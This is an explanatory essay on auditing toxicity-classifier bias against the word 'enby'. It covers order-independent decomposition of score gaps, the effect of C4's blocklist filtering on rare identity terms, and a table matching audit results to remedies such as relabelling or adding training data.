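Gelbach's *When Do Covariates Matter?* (2016) calls this problem sequence sensitivity. PyFixest's *How much do Covariates Matter?*, a guide to a statistics package, illustrates it with wages. Men in its dataset earn 0.474 log points more than women. Adding ethnicity first reduces the gap by 0.038, but adding it last, after education, experience and three other variables, reduces it by only 0.022. To avoid this, Gelbach multiplies each variable's coefficient in the full model by the difference between the groups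 in that variable. The contributions in the table for "enby" are calculated the same way, so they don't depend on the order of the variables.

Another solution is to average a predictor's contribution over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, use it to divide a model's fit among its predictors. Applied to the gap for "enby", the same averaging attributes 0.117 to frequency and 0.063 to subwords, close to the figures in the table. The number of models to fit rises from 16 with four predictors to 1,024 with ten.

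Neither solution can separate predictors that always occur together. If every rare word in the sample were split, many pairs of coefficients would fit the data equally well, and the auditor could only report the combined 0.18.

### Rarity can be part of the harm

A word may be rare because someone removed the text that contained it, so subtracting 0.18 for rarity can hide the effect of that removal. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a web corpus of 156 billion tokens that Google used to train its T5 models. C4's creators discarded every document containing any word from a blocklist, which included "sex" as well as slurs. The blocklist removed 8% of the documents that had passed the other filters, and about a fifth of the text.

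In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into mainly sexual clusters. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Of the identity terms examined, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed along with blocked documents. The blocklist removed an estimated 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. The gap is very large, though the estimates are rough because they come from a dialect model trained on tweets, not web pages.

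Filtering can also affect the subword count. T5's tokeniser learned its vocabulary from the filtered text and splits "sex" into "s" and "ex". A page that explains "enby" could easily contain "sex" and be filtered out too. The same decision to exclude text may therefore have affected both log frequency and subword count.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) uses a 1971 US Supreme Court case to illustrate the general problem. The Duke Power Company promoted only workers with a high-school diploma, which excluded most Black employees, although the diploma had little to do with the job. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have reduced the estimated racial gap in promotions, because the diploma rule caused that gap. On this view, an auditor who controls for rarity and splitting makes the same mistake and lets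 a developer report a bias of 0.24 instead of 0.42.

The evidence about filters is more mixed than the objection suggests. Dodge and colleagues read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged only 22% and 36%, respectively, to be inoffensive and non-sexual. Much of what the blocklist removed might have taught a model to associate these words with pornography or abuse, so the blocklist could raise or lower their toxicity scores overall.

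Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on web pages from 2024. The word list used for C4 flagged sentences containing 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. But a filter that kept pages resembling a corpus of popular Reddit links removed more mentions of men than of women. Perspective, which some developers have used as a filter, removed about 0.1% of mentions in any group. Filtering with a classifier that scores a term too high could make that term rarer in the next model's training text and so raise its score again, but removing 0.1% of mentions would have little effect. Most developers of recent models don't publish enough about their filters for anyone to check whether this happens.

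Still, the objection is right that a gap adjusted for frequency doesn't measure harm. A nonbinary person who loses a post is no better off if the classifier flagged it because a word was rare. An and Rudinger likewise argue that even if splitting names into subwords were the main cause of unequal treatment, that would not settle whether the treatment was fair.

But auditors should still include frequency when explaining why a score is high, as the full regression does. Judging whether the score's effect is acceptable requires different controls. For this, Jung and colleagues recommend controlling only for what could justify the decision. In 2.2 million police stops in New York, they controlled for the estimated chance that a person was carrying a weapon and found substantially larger racial gaps in searches than in a regression that controlled for everything available. For a toxicity score,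 the only relevant justification is that readers object. This justifies 0.06 of the gap for "enby" and leaves 0.36 unjustified, including all 0.18 from rarity and splitting.

Leaving frequency out of the first analysis can lead to a false explanation. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained separate word vectors on tweets from each of 214 US metropolitan areas and measured how negative the associations of typically Black names were. More negative associations correlated with stronger white-over-Black preference on a test of implicit bias (0.23). Controls for poverty, education and similar factors barely changed this association, but controlling for how often Black names appeared in the tweets reduced it to 0.06, which was not significant. The vectors mostly reflected how rare the names were, so it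 would have been a mistake to treat them as a measure of local prejudice. The names still had worse associations, however, where few Black people lived.

An auditor should therefore publish both the unjustified gap of 0.36 for "enby" and the estimate that half of that gap comes from rarity and splitting.

### Choosing a remedy

If a site flags comments above 0.5, rarity and splitting are worth fixing first. Removing the 0.18 they add would lower the average for "enby" to 0.44, while removing the unexplained 0.12 would lower it only to 0.50. The obvious remedy is to train on more text containing the word, but that text may have to be added during pre-training. An and Rudinger found that balancing names in later training had little effect, and they left open whether balancing the pre-training text would work better.

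The auditor should repeat the procedure with hateful templates before recommending a change, because lowering every score for "enby" could also let attacks on nonbinary people go undetected. Several rows of the table can apply to one term.

| Pattern of results | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Equally rare words score about as high as the term, and readers rarely object to it | **More data:** add varied text containing the term, both harmless and hateful, and check whether filters removed such text from pre-training |
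| The band includes zero, or the gap changes greatly with the word list | **Wider reporting:** publish the counts, the band and the result for every list, and collect more test sentences before changing the classifier |
| The term scores well above its controls, and raters who know the group reject many of the toxic labels on comments containing it | **Relabelling:** correct those labels and retrain |
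| The term scores well above its controls, and the toxic labels are right but harmless examples are scarce | **More data:** add harmless comments of the kind people actually write |
| A standard synonym scores much lower, although readers find both words equally acceptable | **Relabelling and more data:** check labels on text in the term's register and add harmless examples of it |
| Readers' judgements depend on who is speaking or where | **Context:** give the classifier the surrounding conversation, or set thresholds for each site |
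| The score is close to the share of readers who object, whoever is speaking | **No change** |
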